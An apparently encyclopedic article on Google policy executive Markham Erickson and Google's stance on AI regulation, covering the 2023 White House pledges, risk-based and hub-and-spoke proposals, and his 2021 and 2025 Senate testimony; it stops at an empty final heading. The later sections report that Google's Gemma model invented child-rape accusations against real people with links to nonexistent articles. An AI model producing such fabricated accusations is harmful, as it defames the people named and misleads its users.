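# Markham Erickson and Google's positions on AI regulation

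## Erickson's career and role at Google

Markham Cho Erickson is a lawyer and a vice president of government affairs and public policy at Google. He leads the company's Centers of Excellence, a global team of legal and policy specialists who advise Google on what positions to take on laws and regulations. Before that he spent more than two decades in private practice, mostly for internet, media and telecommunications companies. He testified for Google in the US Senate on data and competition in September 2021, and he testified there again in October 2025. *Written Testimony* (Erickson, 2025), from the second hearing, gives the same job title.

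Erickson works close to Google's AI policy, but the company's best-known statements on AI regulation appear under the names of more senior executives, especially Kent Walker, the president of global affairs. A position that Walker or the company has published is therefore not, on its own, evidence of what Erickson has said or thinks.

### Private practice

Erickson studied English literature at Wheaton College and law at George Washington University, according to *Markham Cho Erickson*, his biography on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He began representing internet companies in the mid-1990s. His work covered complaints and rulemakings before regulators, legislation, trials and appeals, and government investigations of mergers.

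Erickson was a founding partner of a small firm, Holch & Erickson, before joining the larger Washington firm Steptoe & Johnson as a partner in its telecom, internet and media practice. Eggerton's trade press notice of the move, *Erickson Joins Steptoe as Partner*, also lists him as general counsel to the Internet Association, a trade group, and "longtime lead counsel" to the Open Internet Coalition.

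The coalition supported net neutrality, the principle that companies selling internet connections should treat all traffic alike. Under this rule, a cable company could not slow down a video service that competes with its own channels, or charge the service extra for faster delivery. A biography from Erickson's Steptoe years, on the Practising Law Institute's website, goes further than Eggerton and describes him as lead counsel for internet firms in that debate "since its inception". Law firms write such biographies to win clients, so this one may overstate his role, but the trade notice supports the core of the claim. By then Erickson chaired Steptoe's internet, telecom and technology group. He dealt regularly with the Federal Communications Commission and the Justice Department, and advised technology companies on copyright.

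On net neutrality, the internet companies wanted more regulation of the carriers. At Google, Erickson has mostly had the opposite task, because the rules under discussion would bind his employer.

The White House also appointed Erickson to represent the United States on internet speech and regulation before the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies that agrees on common standards for economic policy. The appointment came before his move to Google, since the Steptoe biography lists it, but neither biography gives the year or the administration.

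### The Centers of Excellence

The team Erickson leads existed before he took charge of it. Google hired Karan Bhatia from General Electric in June 2018 to run its policy office, which had gone years without a major change of strategy. At the time, governments in the United States, India, Ireland, Singapore, Australia and elsewhere were threatening new rules or opening investigations. That September, senators left an empty seat for Google at an intelligence committee hearing after the company declined to send a top executive.

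Until then Google had organized its policy staff by region, and the regions ran separate projects on the same problem with little coordination. Bhatia moved the drafting of policy into "centres of excellence", each responsible for one subject such as data privacy, competition law or economic policy, people familiar with the change told Reuters (*Google policy head retools team for global lobbying push*, 2019). The regional teams could then spend more time with lawmakers and regulators. If Brazil and India both proposed privacy bills, for instance, one group of privacy specialists could draft Google's response to both, and the local offices would take it to their governments.

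In an internal email that Axios obtained for *Scoop* (2019), Bhatia attributed the change to the growing demands on the company. Bhatia also renamed the unit from "Public Policy" to "Government Affairs and Public Policy", which Reuters's sources took as a sign that relationships with officials now mattered more than writing white papers. Much of the white-paper work moved to the centers.

A résumé on the website of the Miller Center (2026), a public affairs institute at the University of Virginia, describes the work of the person who led US competition policy in the centers from November 2019 to December 2022. The job started from Google's business, product and litigation goals. It then involved analyzing federal and state bills, advising the company on its position, building the argument for that position, and presenting it to officials, think tanks and trade associations. The specialists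 therefore do some of the lobbying as well as the research behind it. The Tech Coalition's *Board of Directors* lists the director of another center, which covers privacy, safety and security. The coalition is an industry alliance against the sexual exploitation of children online.

Leslie Miller supervised the centers in June 2019, according to Reuters, and Erickson was leading them by September 2021. The CNAS biography does not give the year he joined Google. It describes the centers as "a hub for strategy and expertise" on policy questions that affect Google's business now and in the future.

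### Who speaks for Google on policy

Bhatia, not Erickson, heads government affairs as a whole. He held the post when he spoke for Google about internet regulation in an interview with Axios (2023), and he still held it in January 2026, when he welcomed John Connell, a Republican senator's chief of staff, as the new head of the US and Canada team (Axios, *Google taps Sen. Todd Young chief for top government affairs role*, 2026). His responsibilities cover the United States and more than 100 other countries, according to *Karan K. Bhatia*, a biography from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The World Economic Forum's *Karan Bhatia* lists a staff of 450 and describes him as the principal policy adviser to Google's chief executive and board.

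Erickson is one of several vice presidents in this organization. Another, Cris Turner, leads policy strategy for particular products, including Search and Ads, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cris Turner*. Roughly speaking, Connell's team deals with lawmakers in Washington and Ottawa, while Erickson's provides expertise on subjects that cut across countries and products, such as AI.

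Kent Walker ranks above them. He had been a federal prosecutor and had advised the US attorney general on technology policy, according to the industry group TechNet, before he joined Google in 2006. He was general counsel when Google decided to run its policy team from its California headquarters, under him, instead of from Washington. 9to5Google's *After nine months without, Google hires new Global Head of Policy* described that change when Bhatia was appointed. As president of global affairs for Google and its parent, Alphabet, Walker oversees the company's dealings with governments around the world. His author page, Google's *Kent Walker*, features a June 2024 post in which he set out seven principles for AI regulation and endorsed five bills in Congress.

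Other Google executives also speak on AI policy. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* that James Manyika, a senior vice president, argued in an October 2026 Bloomberg interview that AI is too important not to regulate and that its capabilities should not advance faster than efforts to manage its risks. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Citing people familiar with the decision, Zhao Ying reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that Hassabis wanted more time for the wider effects of AI, including the design of future regulation.

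In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, into the global affairs organization as part of a wider reorganization due in early September. The move would bring people who look for dangers in new models closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raised a concern about access. These fears are predictions about a reorganization that had not yet happened, and they do not show that any safety finding was softened. They do point to a clear conflict of interest, because a team that finds a serious flaw in a model may sit in the same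 organization as colleagues who are telling governments that the company manages such flaws well.

### The 2021 testimony on data and competition

Erickson testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee on September 21, 2021, alongside a Facebook vice president, an advertising executive, an author and a consumer advocate. IPWatchdog's *Senators Tear into Facebook and Google Reps* (2021) described criticism from both parties. Congress already had several bills aimed at large technology companies. KHSU (2021), a California public radio station, mentioned one of them, the Open App Markets Act, which targeted Apple's and Google's control over their app stores.

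Amy Klobuchar, the Democratic chair, called for intervention in her opening statement, which appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Big Data, Big Questions* (2024). She argued that data can keep competitors out, because a newcomer without much data cannot target advertisements or build algorithms as well as an established company can, and so struggles to reach customers. Her bill would have required dominant companies to prove that their acquisitions and exclusionary conduct did not threaten competition. Mike Lee, the senior Republican, agreed that people give up their data in exchange for "free" services, but warned against punishing companies for growing large.

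In *Written Testimony of Markham Erickson*, Erickson (2021) testified on behalf of Google that the company used personal data to improve its services and, where users' settings allowed, to choose advertisements, but did not sell personal information to anyone. He said users could turn off personalized advertising and that, for new accounts since 2020, Google deleted some data by default after 18 months.

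He then turned to data portability, the ability to move one's data between services. Google's Takeout tool had let people export their data since 2011. By 2021 it covered more than 70 products, and users had exported over a billion gigabytes. Erickson argued that people who can leave easily are not locked in, so Google has to keep them by being better.

Finally, Erickson argued that data alone does not make a product succeed. He said Zoom, Snapchat, Spotify and Pinterest had grown because they offered something new, not because they had obtained data from established companies. He attributed Google's own advantage to its work, citing $27.6 billion spent on research and development in the previous year and more than 600,000 experiments on Search in 2020, which produced over 4,500 improvements. One system, which lets Search recognize that "change laptop brightness" and "adjust laptop brightness"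 mean the same thing, took more than five years to develop.

This is a reasonable reply to the claim that data guarantees success, but Klobuchar claimed only that a rival may fail without data, and none of Erickson's four companies had built a general search engine to compete with Google's. Portability also leaves much of the problem unsolved. It lets one person move photographs or email to another service, while a company building a new search engine would want to learn from the queries of millions of people. The research budget arguably supports Klobuchar's argument, since few newcomers could match it.

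Charlotte Slaiman of Public Knowledge, the consumer advocate at the hearing, instead attributed the problem to "gatekeeper power", a dominant platform's control over other businesses' access to their customers. Better privacy settings and export tools do little to reduce that control.

In his opening statement, Erickson encouraged Congress to pass federal privacy legislation, which he said Google had long supported. This was the only kind of legislation he asked for, and he endorsed none of the antitrust bills in that statement or in his written testimony. He was noncommittal on proposals to make companies share data with competitors, calling the discussions complex and saying that they required clear definitions of the data and services involved. Sheila Colclasure, the advertising executive, also wanted a federal privacy law but warned that the wrong kind could strengthen the largest platforms.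 She argued that a law restricting who may collect data would leave control with the few companies that already had plenty.

AI came up only in passing. The written testimony called it "a transformative technology" and described the free software and datasets that Google had released for developers, but it proposed no rules for AI.

### Federal law and the vocabulary of AI regulation

Erickson also did not ask, in the opening statement or the written testimony, for a single national privacy standard that would replace state laws. Google later pressed for a single federal standard on AI. A federal law does not have to replace state laws, because Congress can set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter.

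A single standard requires federal preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. For example, federal law sets what the Nutrition Facts panel on packaged food must show, and a state cannot make a cereal company print a different one for boxes sold there. A state that wants a stricter label has to persuade the federal government to change it for the whole country. The stakes are higher with AI because preemption can also remove state rules in areas where Congress has put little in their place.

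By July 2023, when Google and six other companies made safety pledges at the White House, the policy debate had shifted from data to AI models. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, so a law that defines them by a fixed number, such as the computing power used in training, may need regular revision.

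In those years, Google preferred risk-based regulation, in which the strictness of the rules depends on the likely harm of a particular use of AI. A program that helps diagnose cancer would face many more duties than one that recommends songs. This approach is hard to apply to frontier models because the same model can do both jobs, and its developer may not know in advance which one a customer will use it for.

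## Voluntary commitments and risk-based rules, 2023 to 2024

On July 21, 2023, Google and six other AI companies made eight voluntary pledges at the White House about how they would develop and release AI. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the pledges were a way for companies to act without one. Google's progress report from later that year, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, reproduces the pledges and lists what the company had done about them.

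The pledges refer to red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, and to model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

| What Google pledged | What Google reported |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security risks, including biological and cyber risks | A dedicated AI Red Team, a company-wide testing event, and a public one at the DEF CON hacker conference |
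| 2. Work toward sharing information with companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | The Frontier Model Forum, founded with other AI companies, and talks at policy events |
| 3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | A published security framework, with internal controls in development |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities | Cash rewards for flaws found in its AI systems |
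| 5. Help users tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated | A test version of SynthID, a watermarking tool for images, and disclosure rules for election ads |
| 6. Publish models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Regular reports, including an update on its AI Principles |
| 7. Prioritize research on societal risks, including bias and privacy | Grants to think tanks and universities |
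| 8. Develop frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Projects on breast cancer, floods, nuclear fusion and protein structures |

No pledge contains a deadline, names an auditor or sets a penalty. The wording is also loose. A company can "invest" in security and still have its model weights stolen, and it can "work toward" sharing information while withholding an alarming discovery. The first pledge calls for outside testers, but the company chooses them, sets how long they get and decides what to do about their findings. Because the sixth gives no date for publication, a company could release a model to millions of people and describe its limitations months later without clearly breaking the pledge.

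The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can pursue a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. Most of the voluntary commitments, though, are too vague for the FTC to show that a company has broken them.

### Google's account of its record

Google reported that more than 2,000 people tested leading language models at the White House-sponsored DEF CON event, and that it separately invited 30 expert bug hunters to examine its public AI products in more depth. It also reported that hundreds of security and safety specialists held over 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model at an internal event.

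These figures measure effort, and Google did not report how many serious flaws the testers found or how many it fixed. Its list also includes no test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, although the pledge specifically mentions biological risks.

The evidence on information sharing is weaker. The Frontier Model Forum is relevant because its members set out to develop common safety standards and benchmarks. But Google also counted as information sharing a kiosk at a conference of state legislators about the safety of Bard, its chatbot at the time. The kiosk was public outreach, which is very different from warning a competitor or a government that a model has developed a dangerous capability.

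On security, Google wrote that it was developing tools, internal standards and technical controls to protect its models. Some vagueness is reasonable because details would help thieves, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Google also cited more than $12 million in rewards it had paid to security researchers the previous year. Those rewards were for work on its products in general, so the figure does not show how much AI testing the pledge produced.

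SynthID was a more direct response to the pledge. Its test version covered only images, while the pledge also covers audio and other visual content, but Google said it was building watermarking and similar techniques into its models from the start. The election rule required advertisers to disclose realistic material that was generated or digitally altered. It applied in every country where Google verifies election advertisers, but it did not cover Google's own models.

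Several entries describe work that began before the pledges. Google's AI Principles date from 2018, and the company traced its efforts back to 2014. Promising to continue good work is fine, but it makes it hard to tell what the White House agreement changed. The eighth pledge was to build advanced AI that helps society, which Google already had strong commercial reasons to do.

In an undated policy paper, *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, Google had recommended stricter checks than any in the pledges. The paper probably predates them, since the latest date in its references is November 2019. Google wrote that self-regulation is vital but "not enough", and proposed that qualified independent auditors periodically review the governance processes of organizations that build or use AI. The auditors would check whether a company has sensible goals for a system, people responsible for meeting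 them and a procedure for catching problems, but they would not test the model itself.

The pledges also did not create a body to review cases in which an AI company found that its safeguards had failed. Cybersecurity had a similar body in the Cyber Safety Review Board, where officials and companies, including Google, examined major incidents and published recommendations. Google's *Responsible AI* cites the board as an example of cooperation on security.

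### Erickson's appearances in 2023

Erickson spoke at one conference shortly before the pledges and was due to speak at another shortly after. On June 27, 2023, he held a 20-minute conversation in Dublin with Stephen Balkam, the founder of the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), at a forum that Google hosted and helped sponsor. They discussed cooperation between policymakers, regulators and industry, and how to keep children safe online while giving parents confidence, according to FOSI's *2023 European Forum* (2023), which does not include Erickson's arguments. A separate panel that afternoon covered generative AI, with a speaker from Microsoft but none from Google.

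The program for Singapore International Cyber Week (SICW, 2023) lists Erickson on an October 17 panel called "Ally or Adversary?", about the relationship between large technology companies and governments. He was the only company representative, alongside officials from Denmark, Germany and Ukraine and the head of Malaysia's cybersecurity agency. The organizers asked what governments and companies should each do to make sure that companies use their technology for good. They mentioned the use of AI to spread malware as one of the threats. The program does not include Erickson's answers, so it does not show what he thought of the White House pledges.

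His biography for the same event, SICW's *Speaker*, does show that AI was part of his job by then. It lists the subjects of the Centers of Excellence as cybersecurity, privacy, content regulation and "emerging technology, such as AI".

Other people made Google's case on AI rules in public. Two days before the pledges, Walker appeared on a panel with Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office, according to the Aspen Security Forum's transcript, *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). WatersTechnology's *Google bullish on AI benefits in the face of fears* reported that in October William Malcolm, a senior privacy lawyer at Google, stressed a risk-based approach at a London summit on AI regulation, where he was the only panelist from a large technology company.

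Walker also wanted government involvement. "This technology won't take care of itself," he told a panel, according to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI ‘going surprisingly well’*. He praised the White House's executive order on AI but asked for an "enabling" regulatory framework, especially as China invested in large language models.

### How Google would measure risk

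Google bases its argument for risk-based regulation on the variety of things AI can do. It wrote in the recommendations paper that no government regulates mathematics or biology as a whole, and that rules for AI should likewise apply to particular uses rather than to the underlying science. The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks, because governments control some laboratory work, such as research on dangerous pathogens, long before anyone turns it into a product.

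Google recommended sorting the uses with a conventional grid that rates severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, and likelihood on five levels, from very unlikely to very likely. A use could count as high risk if it posed a major harm that was likely, a minor harm that was very likely, or a catastrophic harm that was very unlikely. Regulators would issue guidance on where medium risk becomes high.

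Google also argued that it may be irresponsible not to use an imperfect AI system if it does better than the current method at a life-saving task. The company therefore said that a system should usually be compared with the person or process it would replace, with adjustments. A less accurate system might be acceptable for sorting patients in a crisis when there are too few staff. A self-driving car might have to be much safer than a human driver, because plenty of people can drive. A system that is more accurate on average may still be unacceptable if it does much worse for some groups.

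The risk AI poses depends more on the details of its use than on the industry using it. Using facial recognition to confirm a police officer's identity creates a different kind of risk from using it to pick suspects out of a crowd, and AI in a police department's email system may carry little risk at all. An online shop could use AI to discriminate between customers, even though online shopping looks harmless.

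Google would require the organization deploying the system to assess these risks before launch, because only that organization knows how it intends to use the system. Regulators could ask to see the assessment, or the organization could file it confidentially with a certification body. A major change to the product would require a new assessment, but a routine security patch would not. Companies could run confidential pilots within existing rules before any assessment.

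The supplier of a general-purpose component would have much less to do. Google compared the supplier to a brickmaker, who cannot predict every building customers will put up. The supplier could describe how the component works and where it is safe to use, but could not check what customers did with it.

This division of work would suit Google, which sells AI to other businesses, because those businesses would do much of the paperwork. It is also reasonable, since a hospital knows far more about its patients than its software supplier does. But the developer still has to supply a model that is safe for its expected uses. If a model has a dangerous flaw that shows up in many different uses, thousands of customers are poorly placed to find it one by one, and only the developer can fix it in the model itself.

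### Seven principles and the hub-and-spoke model

Walker (2024) proposed a version of this approach for Washington in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*. By June 2024 state legislators had introduced more than 600 AI bills, and Walker wanted "truly national approaches", aligned with international standards where possible. He also called for public spending on innovation and safeguards. On copyright, he defended rules such as fair use that let developers learn from public data, but said website owners should be able to use machine-readable tools to opt out of AI training.

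The remaining four principles concern who should regulate AI and how:

- Regulators should focus on what AI systems produce, instead of trying to manage fast-changing computer science.
- Lawmakers should fill the gaps in existing laws and avoid duplicating them, because "if something is illegal without AI, then it's illegal with AI".
- Existing agencies should handle AI in their own fields. Walker wrote that the country has no "Department of Engines" and no single law for every use of electricity.
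- A central agency should give the others technical help.

The last two make up the hub-and-spoke model. The spokes are the existing regulators of banking, medicine, transportation and other fields. For the hub, Walker suggested an agency like the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurement methods. It would employ AI experts to advise regulators who understand drugs or loans but not language models. That October, in *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, Walker (2024) again argued for improving current legal frameworks instead of "reinventing the wheel", and said that companies needed supportive rules more than they needed subsidies.

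Suppose a hospital licenses a model from Google to tell patients whether their symptoms need urgent care, and an insurance office licenses the same model to draft emails.

For the hospital, the likely regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, including some software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The hospital would first assess the risk, and would probably rate it high because the system could tell someone having a heart attack to stay at home. The FDA would decide how well the system had to perform, perhaps by comparing it with the nurses who answer the same questions by telephone. NIST could help design the tests, such as one that checks whether the advice changes when a patient describes the same pain in different words. If the system failed, the FDA could act against the medical product without stopping the insurance office from using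 the model.

No agency would need to approve the emails, but general law would still apply to them. If someone in the office used the model to write fraudulent messages, the FTC or a prosecutor could act against the fraud, just as they could if the person had written the messages without it.

The difficulty comes when an employee describes chest pains to the email assistant and it tells them not to worry. Nobody sold the assistant as a medical product, and the FDA's authority over software depends largely on its intended purpose. The insurance office had no reason to assess medical risks, and Google could not have known about this conversation in advance. If the employee had asked Google's own chatbot instead, Google would have been both developer and deployer, and so clearly responsible for the risk assessment, but it would still be unclear which agency should check it.

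### The Center for AI Policy's objection

Two weeks after Walker's post, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety rules for advanced AI, replied with its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* (2024). The group supported the principles on innovation, copyright and alignment. It also agreed that existing agencies can handle specialized AI, for example that the aviation regulator could oversee AI-controlled airplanes.

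The group saw no good reason to divide regulation of a general-purpose model among 20 agencies if that model can act as a therapist, an investment adviser, a pharmacist, a taxi driver and a colonel. The developer would have to satisfy many sets of rules, and no agency would develop enough expertise to evaluate an advanced system. The group wanted a single regulator for these models. It liked the idea of a hub but argued that NIST could not do the job because its standards are voluntary.

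Google's best reply is that the 20 agencies would not all regulate the model. The FDA would judge a medical product and a banking regulator would judge a lending system. The deployer of each would be responsible for its assessment, and a developer that only supplied the model would not need 20 approvals. The hub would also spare each agency from hiring a full team of AI experts, while a single AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and transportation from the beginning.

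That addresses much of the complaint about red tape and some of the complaint about expertise, but not the point about authority. While an adviser can tell the FDA how to test a medical chatbot, someone also needs the power to act when a model poses a danger that isn't specific to any one industry. Neither Walker's principles nor the recommendations paper gives the hub that power.

The Center for AI Policy's other main disagreement with Walker was about timing. Walker wanted regulators to focus on outputs and on "points of actual harm". The group asked whether that meant waiting until a new kind of AI had killed people. It pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Those predictions are harmless, but the group argued that the same deep learning principles could help someone find a new poison or design a virus. It said that when a single training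 run uses $100 million of computing power, the developer should have to train the model safely and submit to outside auditors.

Walker had a reasonable concern about such rules. A law aimed at a technique could easily cover AlphaFold along with the hypothetical poison-finder, since the two might be built in much the same way. A spending threshold avoids some of that problem, but it could also cover harmless expensive models and miss harmful cheap ones.

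On catastrophic risks, though, Google's own grid supports the critics more than Walker's principles do, because it allows a catastrophic harm to count as high risk even when it is very unlikely. But Google assigned the assessment to deployers, who become involved only after the developer has built the model, and anyone who steals the weights will not do the assessment. Google did write in the recommendations paper that if a danger is severe and no reliable protection exists, the right decision may be not to release an application, but it left that decision to the company. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google later proposed that an outside body, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), check frontier models before public release.

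## The October 2025 Senate hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee called Erickson to testify on October 29, 2025, about jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes or removes. According to the committee's *Part II of Shut Your App* (2025), it wanted to examine how the Biden administration had pressed technology companies to censor lawful speech, particularly about COVID-19 and elections. Several senators also asked about AI, although it was not the subject of the hearing.

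Erickson appeared with Neil Potts, a Meta vice president, Will Creeley of the free speech group FIRE, and Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge. Tech Policy Press published Lima-Strong's lightly edited *Transcript* (2025), which refers anyone quoting the hearing to the official audio.

### Google's claim of independence

The First Amendment lets officials try to persuade a company to remove speech, but not coerce it. An official may call a video misleading, but adding that the company's next merger needs government approval is probably coercion.

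People silenced by government coercion have trouble proving it, because only the government and the platforms know what they said to each other. Creeley told the committee about *Murthy v. Missouri*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court held that users could not sue over deleted posts because the link between the deletions and government pressure was not clear enough.

Erickson's central claim in his testimony was that Google listens to governments, advocacy groups and users who want content removed or restored, but makes its own decisions under its own policies. He said that Biden officials had pressed the company to remove some COVID-19 videos from YouTube, and that Google had rejected the suggestions that did not fit those policies.

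Erickson's main evidence that Google was willing to refuse government demands came from Russia, where the company would not remove political videos critical of the government. Russian authorities threatened its employees and imposed fines that now exceed the world's GDP. In his written testimony, Erickson added that the fines had forced Google out of the Russian market and that the company had won a ruling against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights.

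Google refused the Russian government at great cost, but this is weaker evidence of how it would act in the United States, where it has much more to lose. Erickson did not tell the committee how many of the Biden administration's suggestions Google had accepted. Applying a policy independently also does not prove that Google wrote it free from pressure.

Potts had said Meta regretted not speaking out more forcefully, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, asked why Google could not express regret too. Cruz brought up a video that compiled Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's claims of election fraud. YouTube had removed it and penalized its creator, then restored it without letting it earn advertising money. Erickson replied that after the states certified the 2020 election, YouTube removed claims of widespread fraud because they might cause real-world harm, and dropped the policy once that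 danger had passed. He acknowledged that Google makes mistakes but did not name one when Cruz asked him to.

Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican who had brought the *Murthy* case as his state's attorney general, challenged Google's claim that it had acted independently. If the Biden administration did not cause YouTube's bans on conservatives, he argued, then Google was responsible for them. That is right as far as it goes, since a company that says it acted freely can't also say the government made it act. Its denial also makes it harder for a banned user to win a case against the government, because the user has to prove that the government caused the ban.

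Democrats challenged the same claim by citing Google's dealings with Trump. Ed Markey pointed out that Trump had urged the Justice Department to prosecute Google, and that the company had later donated to Trump's inauguration and settled a lawsuit with him for $24.5 million. Erickson said that Google had also donated to previous inaugurations. He said the company had not admitted wrongdoing in the settlement or changed any product or policy because of it.

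Erickson was more forthcoming about legislation. In his written testimony, he welcomed a law that would make the government's contacts with companies more transparent, and supported "in principle" some of the proposals in a report by Cruz's staff. At the end of the hearing, Cruz described a bill that would require disclosure of federal requests to remove speech and let people sue the government for censoring them. He asked whether the witnesses supported that approach, acknowledging that they would want to see the text first. Erickson, Potts and Feld said yes. Creeley had just urged Congress to provide both transparency and a right to seek damages.

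This law was easy for Google to support because the government would have the main duties and face the lawsuits. Google already publishes figures twice a year on government requests to remove content.

### AI in the testimony and the questions

Roughly half of Erickson's seven-page written testimony describes the benefits of Google's technology, mostly AI. One system forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead and covers areas in 80 countries where 460 million people live. In 2025, a University of Chicago program used Google's models and others to send forecasts to 38 million farmers in India. The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual delay in the monsoon and let the farmers change their planting plans. Erickson connected this work to the subject of the hearing by crediting America's tradition of free expression with making such discoveries possible.

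Erickson proposed no rules for AI and did not mention Gemini, Google's main AI model and chatbot, or any false or harmful output from Google's models. That is understandable in testimony about jawboning. But his case for AI relied on examples about floods and farming, while the senators asked about journalism, fake videos, historical images and false accusations of rape.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, worried that AI would weaken the news organizations whose reporting it depends on. She compared this to eating the seed corn, and asked Erickson and Potts how information would survive as newspapers closed. Erickson replied that Google had sent readers to publishers free of charge for 25 years, and that publishers could earn money from those readers through advertising or subscriptions.

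That is a fair defense of a search engine that displays links, but a poor answer about AI, because a reader who gets a full summary from a chatbot has less reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting. Cantwell wanted creators to be able to trace the use of their work and demand payment, and said her bill with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would let them do so. Walker's 2024 principles had instead defended developers' right to learn from public data, with a way for websites to opt out. Cantwell asked both companies for a formal answer.

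Amy Klobuchar, who had chaired Erickson's 2021 hearing, raised the use of AI to impersonate people. Someone had altered footage of a real hearing to make her appear to comment on an advertising campaign, and many viewers believed the video. She thanked Google and YouTube for supporting the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness, and asked Potts why Meta did not support it. Potts was not familiar with the bill. Erickson did not discuss it, so the only evidence of Google's support from this hearing is Klobuchar's statement.

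Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, argued that companies could start labeling AI videos that day without Congress telling them to. Google had already promised in 2023 to help users recognize AI-generated content. The fake video of Klobuchar shows the weakness of leaving the decision to each company. She said that Meta had labeled the video, TikTok had removed it and X had done nothing.

Schmitt asked why Gemini had generated an image of George Washington as a Black man. Erickson said this was a mistake in an early version. It was the only specific mistake he admitted at the hearing. He said Google had taken the product down, assigned teams to fix it, and released it again only once satisfied with it. Schmitt cited a Hoover Institution study as evidence that Gemini was still politically biased.

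### Gemma and hallucination

Blackburn's questions concerned Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and run on their own computers. She told Erickson that Gemma had generated a false accusation of child rape against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist from her state. When asked whether Blackburn had defended Starbuck, Gemma answered yes and generated links to nonexistent news stories.

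Blackburn asked how Google trained its models to produce this. Erickson began to say that it used publicly available information, and Blackburn interrupted to say that a made-up story was not publicly available. He then said that large language models "will hallucinate" and that Google worked hard to reduce the problem. Blackburn told him to shut the model down. Erickson said that he did not know of the examples but would take her word for them and follow up.

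A hallucination is a false statement that a language model generates as if it were fact. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, but does not enable it to look up each article. The model answers a question piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of what came before. If the training text repeated a fact many times, the likely answer is usually true, but the model can still produce an answer in the right style when the text contained little about the subject.

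Accurate public information does not prevent false answers, because a model trained on thousands of true reports about scandals can reproduce their form, with a date, an accuser and a politician's response, but attach the wrong name. It can also generate a web address that looks real but leads nowhere, since it produces addresses the same way it produces other text. The wording of a question can make a false answer more likely. Asking whether Blackburn defended Starbuck suggests that he faced an accusation, which makes the model more likely to describe one.

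Erickson was therefore right that hallucination is a general problem with language models, and Blackburn was wrong to assume that the false story must have come from something Google fed into Gemma. But Erickson did not explain in his answer why Google had released a model that would accuse a real person of child rape. Developers can train a model to decline when it has too little information, connect it to a search engine so it can check facts, or block accusations against named people. None of these works perfectly, but they make such answers much less common.

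Blackburn also took the answers as proof of bias against conservatives, but a few false answers about two conservatives cannot establish that. Testing for bias would require asking the same questions about many politicians from both parties and comparing how often the model's answers included a made-up crime.

### Gemma after the hearing

The next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with another example. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had generated a story about a state trooper during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate. There was no such accusation, and the campaign was in 1998. She gave Google a week to explain what caused the answer, how it tests for libel and political bias, and how it would prevent similar answers. She also paraphrased Erickson as calling such failures "unfortunate but expected", a phrase that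 does not appear in the transcript.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, late on Friday, October 31, hours after Blackburn published the letter. Developers could still use Gemma elsewhere. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, called Google's explanation for the removal vague but thought the letter was the likely reason.

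In a second letter on November 19, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Google, in its reply, argued that hallucinations were unavoidable in all language models, distinguished its consumer products from models for developers, and considered removing Gemma from AI Studio sufficient. She objected that developers had already built Gemma into hundreds of applications. She also reported that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question about her, which she took as proof that Google could have prevented the problem.

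The comparison with Gemini is her best argument, although it rests on one question, and Google may have corrected that answer after she complained. The comparison suggests that Google could have made Gemma safer before release, but it does not show that Google could make it permanently safe, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model or remove the protections around it.

Google could switch off Gemini's image generator for everyone, as Erickson said it had done, because the generator ran on Google's computers. It could not do the same with Gemma, because copies were on other people's machines. It could only stop offering new copies and release a better version, which is a strong reason to test an open model thoroughly before release. The case is also hard to reconcile with Google's comparison of a general-purpose supplier to a brickmaker, because Gemma itself produced the false stories.

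Senators had until November 5 to send written questions, and the witnesses had until November 19 to answer. The hearing's official printed record is the U.S. Senate's *Shut Your App* (2025), S. Hrg. 119-441.

### Starbuck's lawsuit

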